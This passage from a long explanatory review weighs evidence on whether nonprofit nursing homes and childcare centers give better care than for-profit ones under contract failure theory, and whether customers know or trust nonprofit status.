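| Period | Residents who went to hospital | Nonprofit difference, ordinary comparison | Nonprofit difference, using distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 17.9% | 1.9 points lower | 3.1 points lower |
| 180 days | 27.8% | 3.0 points lower | 4.9 points lower |

Using the instrument increased the nonprofits' estimated advantage, although the increase could be due to chance. The estimate should have shrunk if healthier residents had been the reason for the advantage. With the instrument, Grabowski and colleagues found that short-stay patients in nonprofits returned to hospital less often within 30 days and made better progress in mobility, pain and everyday functioning. A passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013) adds that comparisons without the instrument had shown no consistent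 pattern across these measures.

The method is valid only if the assumption about distance holds. Long-stay residents who lived near nonprofits were nearly the same age as the others and had similar diagnoses, but they came from somewhat richer and more urban areas, and slightly fewer of them were on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Hirth and colleagues adjusted for these differences. They also checked 4,999 people who had entered a home more than 100 kilometers away, perhaps to be near a daughter. The distances from their old addresses to nearby homes should not matter for these people, and they hardly did.

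### What fewer trips to the hospital mean

A nursing home can have a lower hospitalization rate because it keeps its residents healthier or because it treats sick residents itself instead of sending them to the hospital. To tell these apart, Hirth and colleagues separated out hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often prevent. If nonprofits kept people healthier, these preventable stays should have fallen the most, but in the estimates using distance, the entire reduction came from other stays. Hirth and colleagues concluded that nonprofits are probably more willing or better able to treat residents in-house, though they found it puzzling that the reduction was so one-sided. They also warned that experts disagree about which stays are preventable, with estimates of the preventable share ranging from 23 to 67 percent depending on the method.

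There is fairly strong evidence that nonprofit status affects the care residents receive, but weaker evidence that it makes long-stay residents healthier. This pattern still fits the theory of contract failure fairly well. Treating pneumonia in a nursing home takes nurses' time, while sending the resident to a hospital passes much of the cost to the hospital and its payers. Families know about the transfer but cannot judge whether it was necessary, and an owner who keeps the savings has more reason to order one.

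But even a perfect instrument shows only that a given resident would fare differently in a nonprofit home, not that the ban on paying out profits is the reason. American nonprofits pay no income or property tax and can receive deductible gifts, and they may spend the extra money on care. A test of contract failure has to separate the effect of a weaker temptation to cheat from the other effects of nonprofit status.

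### Residents whom nobody visits

One way to separate contract failure from the effects of tax relief and donations is to compare residents who are easier to cheat with those who are harder to cheat. Tax relief or donations should benefit everyone in a nonprofit home, but the temptation to skimp should be greater for residents who have nobody to notice. Chou (2002), in *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care*, compared residents with and without family to monitor their care, and found that the difference between for-profit and nonprofit homes appeared among those without.

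The theory requires this result, and a general nonprofit advantage in money or skill would not easily produce it. Residents with and without visitors differ in many ways, but that alone would not bias the comparison. It would be biased only if unvisited residents were sicker in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones, in ways not recorded in the data, and visited residents showed no such difference. That could happen, for instance, if church-run nonprofit homes take in lonely people who are otherwise healthy.

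Ben-Ner and colleagues compared homes across kinds of care instead of kinds of resident. They studied Minnesota, where the state sets nursing home prices according to the resident's medical condition and local costs, and homes may not charge more for better care. If for-profit homes offer less there, it cannot be explained by lower prices. The data covered 219 nonprofit, 99 for-profit and 49 local government homes in 2006. The table lists the outcomes roughly from those families can see to those they cannot.

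| Outcome | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 7% more | No |
| Infections | 6% fewer | No |
| Easily visible violations, such as blocked corridors or dirty kitchens | 8% fewer | No |
| Residents' rating of food | 1% higher | No |
| Residents' rating of safety | 1% higher | No |
| Residents' rating of their living environment | 1% higher | Yes |
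| Antipsychotic drugs given without a diagnosis of psychosis | 10% fewer | No |
| Less visible violations, such as faulty wiring or poor infection control | 14% fewer | Yes |
| Residents' overall satisfaction | 1% higher | Yes |
| Relationships with staff and other residents | 2% higher | Yes |

Homes in Minnesota differ little on these ratings, so the nonprofit advantage of a percent or two in satisfaction and relationships is more than a third of the typical spread between homes. The estimates hold nursing hours constant, so they exclude any benefit from nonprofits hiring more nurses.

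The contrast between visible and hidden quality is less certain than the last column suggests. The estimate for visible violations is so imprecise that nonprofits could have anywhere from 25 percent fewer to 14 percent more, a range that includes the estimate for hidden violations. When Ben-Ner and colleagues stopped adjusting for differences between counties, the contrast disappeared: nonprofits had 18 percent fewer visible violations and 16 percent fewer hidden ones, though the figure for visible violations was only weakly significant. The ordering is also debatable, since residents know whether they are satisfied. Ben-Ner and colleagues put satisfaction among the hidden outcomes because relatives usually choose the home and may not be able to tell whether a complaint reflects the home or the illness.

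Fixed prices also make it harder to explain how nonprofit homes survive. In the numerical example, the nonprofit founder does better because buyers pay her 100 and pay the for-profit founder only 60. If the state sets the price at 80 for both, the for-profit founder cuts corners and nets 28, while the honest nonprofit founder nets 10. At any fixed price that covers honest service, she would do better running the firm for profit. Yet Minnesota had more than twice as many nonprofit homes as for-profit ones. Trust might help nonprofit homes fill more beds even when it can't raise their prices, but tax exemption, donations and the backing of religious bodies, which about a third of them had, are at least as likely to explain their numbers. So although the Minnesota data are good evidence of how nonprofit managers behave, they are poor evidence that this behavior keeps the homes in business.

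### COVID-19

During the pandemic, figures on infections and deaths in nursing homes became public. In *Ownership, Asymmetric Information, and Quality of Care for the Elderly*, Alexeev, Dedyukhin and Polishchuk (2024) reasoned that for-profit homes would now have to compete on an aspect of quality that had been hidden. Infection rates in for-profit and nonprofit homes in the United States differed significantly at first, but the gap narrowed steadily until it was no longer statistically detectable. Alexeev and colleagues attribute the for-profit homes' catching up to greater transparency.

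The timing is consistent with an effect of visibility, but other things also changed in those months. Protective equipment became easier to buy, staff learned how the virus spread, and vaccines arrived. Homes with bad early outbreaks also had fewer people left who had never been infected. All of these would have narrowed the gap even if no family had looked at the figures.

Infection rates are also an ambiguous measure of good care, because a home with few infections may have kept residents alone in their rooms for a year. *Understanding Nonprofit and Government Ownership*, a paper on the same period, notes that strict isolation was expected to slow the virus but also to harm residents' mental health, possibly causing more deaths from other causes.

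Other researchers disagree about whether nonprofit homes did better at all. In American University's *Nursing Home Management and Public Health Crises*, Amirkhanyan reports that residents of public and nonprofit homes were significantly less likely to catch COVID-19 or die of it in the first year than residents of for-profit homes. Nistotskaya and Dahlstrom (2024) reviewed the wider literature and found no systematic link between ownership and outcomes. Their review does not refute Alexeev and colleagues, because if the gap did close over time, we would expect studies of different months to disagree. But it does mean that the COVID-19 evidence supports contract failure less strongly than Chou's comparison of residents does.

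### Whether nonprofits improve their competitors

In Hirth's 1999 model, for-profit homes skimp less on care where nonprofits are common, because their remaining customers would notice. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) tested this using the nonprofit share of each local market and found that a higher share improved care in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole.

A high nonprofit share might only reflect local people's insistence on good care. Grabowski and Hirth therefore used instruments again, this time the growth in demand for nursing homes and the share of local hospitals that were nonprofit. Ben-Ner and colleagues doubt both because growing demand may affect quality directly, and so may hospitals, which compete with nursing homes for some patients. These instruments are less convincing than distance. Ordinary competition could also produce the result without sorting customers, if nonprofits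 offer better food and newer rooms and their rivals have to match them.

If the spillover is real, comparing the two kinds of home understates what nonprofits contribute. In a town where enough uninformed families choose nonprofits, for-profit homes might give equally good care, and a researcher would find no gap even though the nonprofits had closed it. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers*, a study of Sweden, found no significant differences between nonprofit and for-profit homes. Public homes still dominate there, and Ronald and colleagues note that for-profit care tends to be better where the nonprofit or public sector is large. But the spillover argument can explain both a gap and its absence, so it needs direct evidence, which so far rests mainly on two debatable instruments.

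### Recent evidence from Australia

The meta-analysis covered studies only up to 2003, most of them American. Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, examined 205,079 people who entered homes in three Australian states between 2013 and 2018. They matched residents of different kinds of home on age, diagnoses, medicines, earlier hospital visits and other characteristics, and followed them for a year.

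In metropolitan areas, where 69 percent of the residents lived, the risk of death was 13 percent higher in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones. In inner regional areas, which lie outside the big cities but within reasonable reach of services, it was 17 percent higher. In remote areas there was no difference. In every area, emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays were about equally common in both kinds of home.

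Mortality is a nearly pure case of hidden quality. Residents are old and ill when they arrive, so a family whose mother dies after eight months cannot tell whether she would have lived longer elsewhere. The difference is visible only in statistics on thousands of residents. But matching can adjust only for what the registry records, so this study is more exposed to selection bias than the American studies that used distance.

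Nonprofits also did better on different outcomes in the two countries. American nonprofits sent fewer long-stay residents to hospital, but Hirth and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths among residents who had not gone to hospital. Australian nonprofits had fewer deaths but just as many hospital visits as for-profit homes. The theory of contract failure does not predict which hidden aspect of care a for-profit home will neglect, so its supporters can count either result as a success. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

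Nobody can keep a government home's surplus as profit, so a theory based on profit implies that these homes should resemble nonprofits. In inner regional Australia, their residents had a 32 percent lower risk of an emergency visit than nonprofit residents but a 20 percent higher risk of death. Government homes may have cared for sicker people or had worse access to hospitals. Whatever the reason, banning profit was not enough to produce the nonprofits' results, and a low rate of hospital visits did not mean that more residents survived.

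### Stronger incentives inside the for-profit form

If a weaker incentive to profit protects residents, care should worsen when that incentive grows. Private equity purchases of for-profit homes can test this without comparing different legal forms, because private equity firms buy companies to raise their profits and usually resell them. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 homes that private equity firms had bought with 9,562 other for-profit homes, before and after the purchases. Emergency visits and hospital stays for preventable conditions, as well as costs, rose in the acquired homes relative to the others.

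Hirth and colleagues had found no effect of nonprofit status on preventable stays, so private equity ownership may change care differently from ordinary for-profit ownership. Alternatively, the buyers may have picked homes that were about to get worse. Evidence from the pandemic did not settle which explanation is right. A 2020 study from Weill Cornell, described in Healthcare Brew's *As private equity firms buy up nursing homes* (2025), found no significant effect of private equity ownership on staffing, COVID-19 cases or deaths, though the acquired homes tended to have less protective equipment.

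Buyers other than private equity firms also matter. Rahja and colleagues cite a study in which hospital stays and complaints increased in the two years after for-profit providers acquired homes. Quality declined most clearly where the buyer was small or already had a poor record in its other homes. Ownership form therefore appears to be a rough guide to how hard an owner will push for profit.

### Motive or market segmentation

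Contract failure theory attributes better care in nonprofit nursing homes to the rules on what managers may do with a surplus. Cho and Zhu (November 2025) challenge this explanation using a structural model, a method of estimating the preferences behind people's choices and using them to predict how a market would behave under other conditions. They attribute the higher quality of nonprofit homes to market segmentation, in which the two kinds of home serve different groups of customers, rather than to a difference in motive.

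The running example shows how this could happen without any cheating. Suppose families can see exactly what they are buying. Full service costs 60 and reduced service costs 40. Some families value the difference at 40, and others, who have less money or different needs, value it at 15. Sellers will offer full service to the first group and reduced service to the second, because the second group would rather save 20. If nonprofits mostly serve the first group, perhaps because churches founded them in prosperous neighborhoods a century ago, they will provide better care, but a for-profit home with the same customers would provide it too.

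German data are compatible with this account. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) examined quality audits of all 10,168 German nursing homes. For-profit homes did worse in five of six categories and charged about 10 percent less. These results do not show whether residents preferred cheaper care or, as contract failure predicts, would only pay less because they expected for-profit homes to provide lower quality.

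The studies based on distance also cannot separate motive from segmentation. A person who enters a nonprofit home because it is nearby will benefit if nonprofit homes are better for any reason. Separating the two requires comparing different owners serving the same customers.

English data partly provide this. Bach-Mortensen, Goodair and colleagues (2025), in *Resident funding and care home quality*, studied inspection ratings for 14,444 care homes from 2021 to 2023. The state pays for English residents with few assets, and the rest pay for themselves. Self-funded residents are more lucrative. A 2018 report by the competition authority found that they paid 41 percent more on average than state-funded residents of the same homes. The table gives the estimated chance that inspectors rated a home good or outstanding.

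| Residents who pay for themselves | For-profit homes | Nonprofit homes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.1% | 85.6% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 87.3% | 87.9% | 0.6 points |

The second row gives some support to Cho and Zhu's explanation. Where most residents pay for themselves, for-profit homes do about as well as nonprofits, so the profit motive does not inevitably lead to worse care. An owner has good reason to earn a high rating if it attracts people who pay 41 percent more. The first row is harder to explain by segmentation. If only the mix of residents mattered, homes with the same mix should get the same ratings whoever owned them, but only nonprofits kept up their quality for poorer residents.

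This evidence has limits. The share of residents who pay for themselves is a crude description of a home's customers, since two homes with the same share may differ in many other ways. The sample also includes homes for younger people with disabilities. Among homes registered to care for older people, the average nonprofit advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Finally, the ratings are public, so they measure quality that families can look up rather than the hidden quality that contract failure is about.

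Customers can choose between homes only by the quality they can see, so segmentation should produce gaps in visible quality at least as large as those in hidden quality. Contract failure predicts larger gaps in hidden quality. Chou's finding that the gap appears where family monitoring is absent favors contract failure. So does the pattern in Minnesota, where homes could not compete for different customers on price, but the estimates there are too imprecise to be strong evidence. Any model estimated from recorded quality, including a structural one, will also have trouble detecting a motive that mainly affects unrecorded quality.

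When a nursing home changes its legal form, the building and many of the residents stay the same, so conversions can help separate the effect of legal form from other differences between homes. Ronald and colleagues report that some measures of quality declined after American and Swedish homes became for-profit, as contract failure predicts. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but the improvement began before the new form could have affected anyone's incentives. Homes that convert are probably also unusual in other ways, and Hirth and colleagues report only about 75 American conversions a year in each direction.

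Nonprofits and for-profits attract different buyers in both the Glaeser-Shleifer model and Hirth's, so finding that the two kinds of home serve different people does not by itself count against contract failure theory. The theory fails if a for-profit owner would treat the same customers as well as a nonprofit does. In that case, families could still use nonprofit status to judge what sort of home to expect. But an owner who gave up her right to profits to win trust would be just as tempted to cut corners as before, so families would have no reason to trust her more.

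## Quality in nonprofit and for-profit childcare centers

Parents pay for childcare, but their children receive it, usually while the parents are at work. A two-year-old cannot report much about her day, and crying at drop-off does not mean that the center is bad. Cleveland (2008), in *If it don't make dollars*, writes that the most important part of quality is how caregivers treat the children, which is hard to judge and may change when a parent walks in. He quotes the economist James Walker, who thought that parents remain partly uninformed even after using a center for a long time. Childcare is therefore close to a credence good, and contract failure should apply to it at least as well as to nursing homes.

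### What observers see and what parents see

*The Market for Child Care* (Mocan 2002) distinguishes structural quality from process quality. Structural quality covers features that researchers can count, such as the number of children per caregiver, the staff's training and how often staff leave. Process quality is what the children experience. To measure it, trained observers spend at least half a day in a classroom and score items such as meals, naps and conversation from 1 (inadequate) to 7 (excellent), with 4 counting as mediocre. The two kinds of quality are only loosely related. Mocan and his co-authors estimated that an average American center would have to go from 5.4 children per caregiver to 1.6 to become a good one through that change alone.

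*Can consumers detect lemons?* (Mocan, 2006) compared observers' ratings of childcare rooms with parents' ratings. In 1993, observers rated 746 rooms in 400 centers in California, Colorado, Connecticut and North Carolina, and 3,490 parents answered the same questions about their own children's rooms. The average score was 4.3 from observers and 5.5 from parents. Parents were too generous even about things they could check, such as whether children were kept clean and neat, which parents scored 5.7 on average and observers scored 3.7.

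Parents' higher scores partly reflect easier grading, since they rose with the observers' scores over the lower part of the scale, where parents could tell bad rooms from mediocre ones. But on most questions, parents' scores stopped rising at around the mediocre level, so parents could not tell mediocre rooms from good ones.

A center that improves from mediocre to good therefore gains little from doing so. Mocan estimated that the improvement costs $243 to $324 per child per year in 1993 dollars. Blau and Mocan's *The Supply of Quality in Child Care Centers* (2002) found that better centers earned only slightly more revenue. Mocan describes the result as a "market for lemons", in which good sellers eventually leave because they cannot charge for their quality.

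Parents also judged quality from clues, most of which were misleading. If the director of a nonprofit center spoke very well, parents overrated the aspects of care they could not easily see by an extra half point. Parents who dropped in unannounced judged quality less accurately than those who did not. Parents underrated centers that had to meet stricter public standards, although observers found these centers better than average. They did not treat for-profit status as a sign of either higher or lower quality.

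### Canada, and why the size of the market matters

In *The nonprofit advantage*, Cleveland and Krashinsky (2009) analyzed observations of 325 classrooms in 234 Canadian centers. The nonprofits had fewer children per caregiver, better-educated staff and directors, and more professional development. After adjusting for these differences and for the centers' finances and clientele, they still found moderately better quality in the nonprofits. They suggest that nonprofit staff may be more motivated or better managed.

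They then divided the centers by local demand. The nonprofit advantage was particularly strong in "thick" markets, where enough families want high quality for a center to specialize in it. In "thin" markets, nonprofits provided no higher quality than for-profits with the same staff and resources.

The running example can explain this. Full service again costs 60 and reduced service costs 40. Every family would pay 60 for reduced service, but some would pay 100 for full service and others only 75. In a city, a trusted center can fill its rooms with families who would pay 100 and earn a surplus of 40 per child. In a small town, it may need both groups. If it charges everyone the same price, it earns 15 per child from full service at 75 and 20 from reduced service at 60, so it does better by openly offering reduced service, even if every parent trusts it.

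This is a problem for any version of the theory in which limiting profit is enough to produce good care. Caregivers are presumably no easier to watch in a small town than in a city, so nonprofits should have an advantage there too. Gossip might keep small-town owners honest, which would close the gap by raising quality at for-profit centers. But Cleveland thinks competition in thin markets pushes nonprofits toward lower quality, which fits the example better. The pattern would also make sense if nonprofits mainly serve families who want to pay for better care, as Cho and Zhu argue about nursing homes.

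Data from Toronto provide better evidence on hidden quality. A study by Cleveland analyzed Toronto's 2007 inspections of 644 centers, nearly all the centers that the city ran or where it paid for subsidized places. For-profit centers scored 5 to 6 percentage points below nonprofits in infant, toddler and preschool rooms, and the gap was widest in how caregivers interacted with children. After adjustment for money or staffing, nonprofits still scored 4 to 9 points higher on interactions and 3 to 6 points higher on the classroom as a whole. Contract failure predicts that nonprofits will score higher, as they did here. However, nobody had formally validated the city's scoring, and the for-profit centers tended to specialize in serving subsidized families. City-run centers scored higher than the nonprofits, so something besides the absence of owners must also raise quality.

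*Improving child care services for Canadian families*, an advocacy document from the Association of Day Care Operators of Ontario, objects that Canadian studies tend to ignore provinces' discrimination against for-profit centers. A center with less public money would offer less. But Doherty, Friendly and Forer, in a 2002 study that Cleveland reviews, looked only at provinces and centers without such differences in public funding or donated resources, and still found an important gap in quality. The exception was New Brunswick, where incomes and fees were low and the two kinds of center were about equally good.

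### American centers

The four-state American data are much less favorable to nonprofits. According to Cleveland's review, the original 1995 report on those data found better care in nonprofits only in North Carolina, which had lax regulations. Morris and Helburn then tested whether for-profit centers economized on the aspects of care that parents could not see while maintaining the visible ones. They found this only in North Carolina.

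That is about as direct a test of contract failure as anyone has made in childcare, and the results mostly went against the theory. Perhaps stricter rules elsewhere left owners less room to skimp, which would mean regulation can substitute for the nonprofit form, but four states are too few to tell. Mocan concluded from the same data that nonprofits don't make up for parents' lack of information about quality. He also reported signs that nonprofits with very clean reception areas gave worse care in ways parents couldn't easily see, but in his published estimate for hidden quality as a whole, that effect is too small and uncertain to rely on.

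The answer also depends on which nonprofits one counts. Sosinsky, Lord and Zigler (2007), in *For-profit/nonprofit differences in center-based child care quality*, used a study by the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) that followed children from infancy to prekindergarten. They divided each legal form in two. In preschool rooms, the general order was:

| Type of center | Quality |
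|---|---|
| Nonprofit, not religious | Highest |
| Nonprofit, religious | Intermediate |
| For-profit, independent | Intermediate |
| For-profit, part of a chain | Lowest |

The order did not hold on every measure. At age four and a half, children in chain centers received less warm and responsive care even after Sosinsky and colleagues adjusted for family background, staff and structural quality, but at age three they did not. Mocan's estimates, which hold other features of a center constant, do not show chains doing worse than other for-profit centers.

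The two datasets agree better about religious centers. Mocan found that church sponsorship lowered a room's score by about 0.4 points, other things equal. Religious owners may be more honest, as Glaeser and Shleifer suggested, but that evidently does not lead to good childcare. The Glaeser-Shleifer model more easily explains the middle ranking of independent for-profits. An owner who sees the same families every morning may feel worse about shortchanging them than a chain's distant investors would, and in the model this can keep quality up without any limit on profit.

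### Australia's for-profit centers

For-profit providers have taken over most of the Australian market and now hold 74 percent of the places in long day care, the usual full-day center, according to *The price of a place*, a report from the Mitchell Institute in Melbourne (Hurley, Pilcher and Tham, 2026). The total number of long day care places grew from 190,900 in 2000 to over 720,000 in 2025.

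Regulators rate Australian childcare centers against a national standard. In the University of Sydney's *What is going wrong with childcare in Australia?*, Marianne Fenech and Gabrielle Meagher report that 11 percent of rated for-profit long day care centers fell short of the standard, compared with 7 percent of nonprofits. Thirteen percent of for-profits exceeded it, compared with 28 percent of nonprofits. They also cite the competition authority's finding that large for-profit providers spend significantly less on staffing and employ less experienced teachers.

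Guardian Childcare and Education, a for-profit provider, argues that such comparisons are unfair (Alston 2026, *Caution urged on “unfair” childcare stereotypes as Guardian warns against ownership labels*). It says that nonprofits run many preschools with short sessions, where high ratings are easier to earn. It adds that new centers rarely exceed the standard in their first five years, and that for-profits run more than 90 percent of centers that young.

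The objection about preschools does not affect Fenech and Meagher's figures, which already cover only long day care. Guardian's own figure for community long day care centers, 26 percent exceeding the standard, is close to theirs and twice the for-profit share. The objection about the centers' age is stronger, because age could explain much of the gap in the share exceeding the standard. Only a comparison of centers of the same age would show how much.

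Enforcement records show the same pattern as the ratings. Hurley and colleagues found that centers run by large for-profit providers were more than three times as likely as those run by other large providers to have had an enforcement action in the past two years. But Fenech and Meagher count only 25 large long day care providers, 21 of them for-profit, so the comparison may depend on a few organizations. Hurley and colleagues also note that many nonprofit centers have low ratings and serious compliance problems.

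The argument over ownership became urgent in March 2025, when the television program *Four Corners* reported cases of sexual abuse in childcare centers and of children restrained for hours in high chairs. Police have also charged one childcare worker with more than 70 sexual offenses. In August 2025 the Senate opened an inquiry to examine, among other things, how for-profit incentives affect quality and safety.

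In March 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee made 23 recommendations in *Quality and safety of Australia's early childhood education and care system*. None would limit for-profit ownership, but one would stop any provider from opening more centers while its existing ones do not consistently meet the national standard.

Witnesses gave the committee reasons to doubt that ownership or any available statistic is a good measure of safety. The report's chapter *Safety in childcare* cites a Queensland review of one convicted abuser, which found that 74 percent of the centers where he had worked met or exceeded the standard. For-profit providers argued that a high number of reported incidents may reflect more honest reporting, and the national regulator partly agreed. Sarah Davies, who runs the Alannah and Madeline Foundation, called it "dangerous" to sort centers by profit status when thinking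 about safety, because she knew small private providers as ethical as any nonprofit.

The Centre for Future Work wants public money to go only to nonprofit and government providers. In its advocacy report *The real cost of profit*, Macdonald and Saunders argue that nonprofits provide better care on average, generally charge less, and keep their staff longer.

The abuse cases provide little evidence about contract failure. An owner gains nothing when an employee abuses a child, so a limit on profit would not remove a motive. Such a limit could matter indirectly, because an owner saves money by running a center with few, inexperienced or constantly changing staff, and colleagues who barely know each other are less likely to notice that something is wrong. Even if this leads to a measurable difference across thousands of centers, it may not help a parent much in judging a particular one.

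### Why for-profit centers grew anyway

Australian nonprofits kept their share of the childcare market only while the government excluded for-profit centers from subsidies. If parents had chosen nonprofits because they could not judge quality, nonprofits should have kept that share afterward too. In 1990 community nonprofits offered 40,000 subsidized places. The next year the government let for-profit centers receive the same subsidies, and from 2000 it made them more generous. It pays the subsidy to whichever approved center a child attends, up to an hourly limit based on average fees.

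Such a subsidy favors the for-profit form in the running example. Suppose the government pays 40 per child whatever the quality, and centers keep all of it as surplus. The for-profit founder, who cuts corners, nets 48 instead of 8. The honest nonprofit founder goes from 20 to only 40, because she gets half the value of each dollar of surplus. She does worse than the for-profit founder once the subsidy exceeds 24. Real centers do not keep the whole subsidy, but they do keep some of it, since the competition authority found that fees tended to rise after subsidies did.

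For-profit firms could also expand faster. ABC Learning, an Australian childcare company, listed on the stock market in 2001 and bought out most of its corporate rivals. By early 2008 it had an estimated 30 percent or more of the country's childcare places and drew 40 percent of its revenue from government subsidies. Nonprofits cannot sell shares, and Cleveland reports that most Canadian lenders would not lend to them on the same terms as for-profit firms. He expected nonprofits to lose market share whenever governments expand childcare quickly. This happened in Australia, where the number of for-profit long day care centers grew by 60 percent between 2013 and 2023, while the number of nonprofit ones grew by 4 percent.

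Distrust of profit does not seem to have slowed this growth much. If worried parents preferred nonprofits, for-profit centers should be less likely to open near nonprofit ones. *Provision and price of child care services*, a study of where American centers open, found no significant effect of this kind, though it could have missed a modest one.

Canada had the opposite mix from Australia. About 80 percent of its centers were nonprofit when Cleveland wrote in 2008, and Toronto had refused new contracts to for-profit operators since 2004. Canadian parents cannot observe their children's care any better than Australian parents can, so public funding rules explain the difference between the two countries much better than parents' trust does.

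## Whether customers know about nonprofit status and pay for it

Customers can reward a nonprofit only if they know it is one. Suppose half the sellers in the running example are nonprofits and customers cannot tell which. Every customer then pays 80, the value of average quality. At that price, the honest nonprofit founder does worse than a for-profit founder who cuts corners, just as when the state fixes the price. As the share of nonprofits shrinks as a result, the price falls toward 60.

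Besides knowing which firms are nonprofit, buyers must trust nonprofits more than for-profit firms and care enough to choose them or pay them more. A family might trust nonprofits and still pick the nearest nursing home without asking whether it is nonprofit.

### What customers know

In 1993 Elizabeth Mauser surveyed parents whose children attended nonprofit day care centers. Malani and David (2008) report in *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?* that only 56 percent correctly identified their center as nonprofit, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between nonprofit and for-profit, and that 14 percent called nonprofit status an important consideration in choosing the center. Mauser did not survey parents at for-profit centers, so her figures do not show how many of those parents wrongly thought their center was nonprofit.

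Malani and David also describe a poll about Columbia/HCA, a for-profit hospital chain, taken after a series of scandals had put the company in the news. Twelve percent of respondents knew it was for-profit, 30 percent thought it was nonprofit, and the rest did not know. But the pollsters asked the general public, and many respondents may never have needed to choose a hospital where the chain operated.

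In 1981 a telephone survey of 225 households in New Haven found that many people could not identify local nonprofits as nonprofits, though most had probably never used these organizations. In reply, Hansmann (1981) repeated that contract failure is much weaker for commercial nonprofits than for donative ones. He also argued that a customer's ignorance does not count against the theory if she had no choice of provider.

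Taylor, Franz and colleagues (2023) answered part of this objection in *Public perceptions of US for-profit, nonprofit, and public hospitals* by asking people about hospitals near their homes. They surveyed 2,569 American adults online in November 2022. About 87 percent said that they or someone in their household had been a patient at one of the local hospitals they were shown, and 74 percent lived in an area with hospitals of more than one ownership type.

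The survey first explained the three types of hospital and how common each was. Even so, only 24 percent of respondents correctly identified a familiar local nonprofit hospital as nonprofit, fewer than would have been right by guessing. Respondents classified 23 percent of the local hospitals as nonprofit and 43 percent as for-profit, when the true figures were 61 and 21 percent. Having worked at a hospital, received care there or donated to it made no significant difference to accuracy.

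Respondents did better with St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, one of six nationally known hospitals in the survey. About three quarters of those who had heard of it knew it was nonprofit, compared with 42 percent for the Mayo Clinic and 34 percent for the Cleveland Clinic. St. Jude is also famous for asking the public for donations, and such requests may be the main way people learn that a hospital is nonprofit.

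### Whom customers trust

People who know little about a hospital's legal form may still have opinions about nonprofits in general. Schlesinger, Mitchell and Gray (2004) argue in *Restoring Public Legitimacy to the Nonprofit Sector* that nonprofits have lost legitimacy in America partly because the public understands little about them. They also reviewed surveys from 1985 to 2000 about medical care. According to Malani and David's summary of that review, roughly two thirds of respondents considered nonprofit hospitals more trustworthy, but a majority thought for-profit hospitals gave better care. A third could not coherently define nonprofit ownership.

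A patient may trust a nonprofit hospital not to cheat her and still expect better care from a for-profit one, because she thinks its surgeons are more skilled or its equipment is newer. *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent* (Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner, 2010) reports three experiments in which consumers saw nonprofits as warmer but less competent, and were less willing to buy from them because they doubted their competence. The difference in willingness to buy disappeared when subtle cues made a nonprofit seem more credible.

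Buyers' doubts about a nonprofit's competence can cancel the benefit of their trust. If buyers in the example trust the nonprofit completely but think its honest service is worth 70 instead of 100, the surplus is 10 and the founder nets 5. She would net 8 by running a for-profit firm that nobody trusts.

These opinions also shift with the news. Managed Care, a trade magazine, reported on a Kaiser/Harvard survey taken while the press was scrutinizing Columbia/HCA. Within a few months, the share of Americans who thought for-profit hospitals gave better care had fallen until the public rated for-profit and nonprofit hospitals about equally, though most people had probably learned nothing new about the law on distributing profits.

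By the 2022 survey, the difference in trust had nearly vanished. Taylor and colleagues asked people how often they could trust each type of hospital to do what was right for them, on a scale from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). Nonprofit hospitals averaged 2.91, public ones 2.85 and for-profit ones 2.83. Trust in hospitals overall may have fallen sharply since then. HFMA, an association for health care finance managers, reports that in a survey by the consulting firm Jarrard, 76 percent of respondents in 2025 said that hospitals focus mainly on making money, up from 23 percent in 2022. Most American hospitals are nonprofit, so the respondents who gave this answer either did not know that or did not think it made much difference.

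Trust in nonprofits is also of little use to customers who cannot tell which sellers are nonprofit. *The Discerning Consumer*, which Taylor and colleagues cite, surveyed 1,169 university students in Toronto. The students trusted nonprofits more and said they would prefer them for health care, but most could not correctly identify well-known nonprofits.

### What nonprofits tell their customers

If nonprofit status attracted customers, one would expect nonprofits to advertise it. Malani and David surveyed more than 2,800 American hospitals, nursing homes and child care providers to see whether nonprofits do. They searched the websites of up to 20 nonprofit hospitals and 20 nonprofit nursing homes from each state, and looked up providers in the 2002 yellow pages of ten medium-sized cities. No national list showed which child care providers were nonprofit, so they telephoned nearly a thousand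 to ask.

The table gives the share of nonprofits that mentioned their status, with religious affiliation for comparison.

| What the nonprofit mentioned, and where | Hospitals | Nursing homes | Child care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit status, in the yellow pages | 2.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Nonprofit status, on the home page | 18% | 26% | not studied |
| Nonprofit status, anywhere on the website | 61% | 65% | not studied |
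| Religious affiliation, in the yellow pages (religious nonprofits only) | 100% | 26% | 56% |
| Religious affiliation, anywhere on the website (religious nonprofits only) | 72% | 86% | not studied |

Expense doesn't explain why nonprofits leave their status out of their listings. A full-page advertisement cost between $1,685 and $3,025 a month in the four cities where Malani and David asked, and adding a word to an existing one would cost far less. Accredited child care providers mentioned their accreditation in their listings 77 percent of the time. Malani and David also note that no hospital or nursing home seems to have "nonprofit" in its name.

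They also interviewed the marketing directors of three hospitals. All three said they would, other things equal, mention nonprofit status in their advertisements because consumers view it favorably. None knew whether their current yellow pages advertisements did.

Malani and David found limited and partly contradictory evidence that hospitals rely on a religious or academic connection instead of mentioning their nonprofit status. A religious hospital might not bother to call itself nonprofit if people assume that church hospitals are. Hospitals with neither connection should then mention their status more often, but they did not. Religious hospitals were somewhat less likely than others to mention it.

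Malani and David concluded that their results give the signaling theory little support, but they did not claim to have disproved it. Hospital websites might be aimed at doctors, who already know which hospitals are nonprofit and can tell their patients. Nonprofits might make their status known through television, newspapers or personal recommendation, which the study did not cover. Some patients might also see nonprofit status as a sign of inefficiency, so advertising it would lose as many customers as it gained. In fields such as disaster relief, where every provider is nonprofit, nobody needs to say so.

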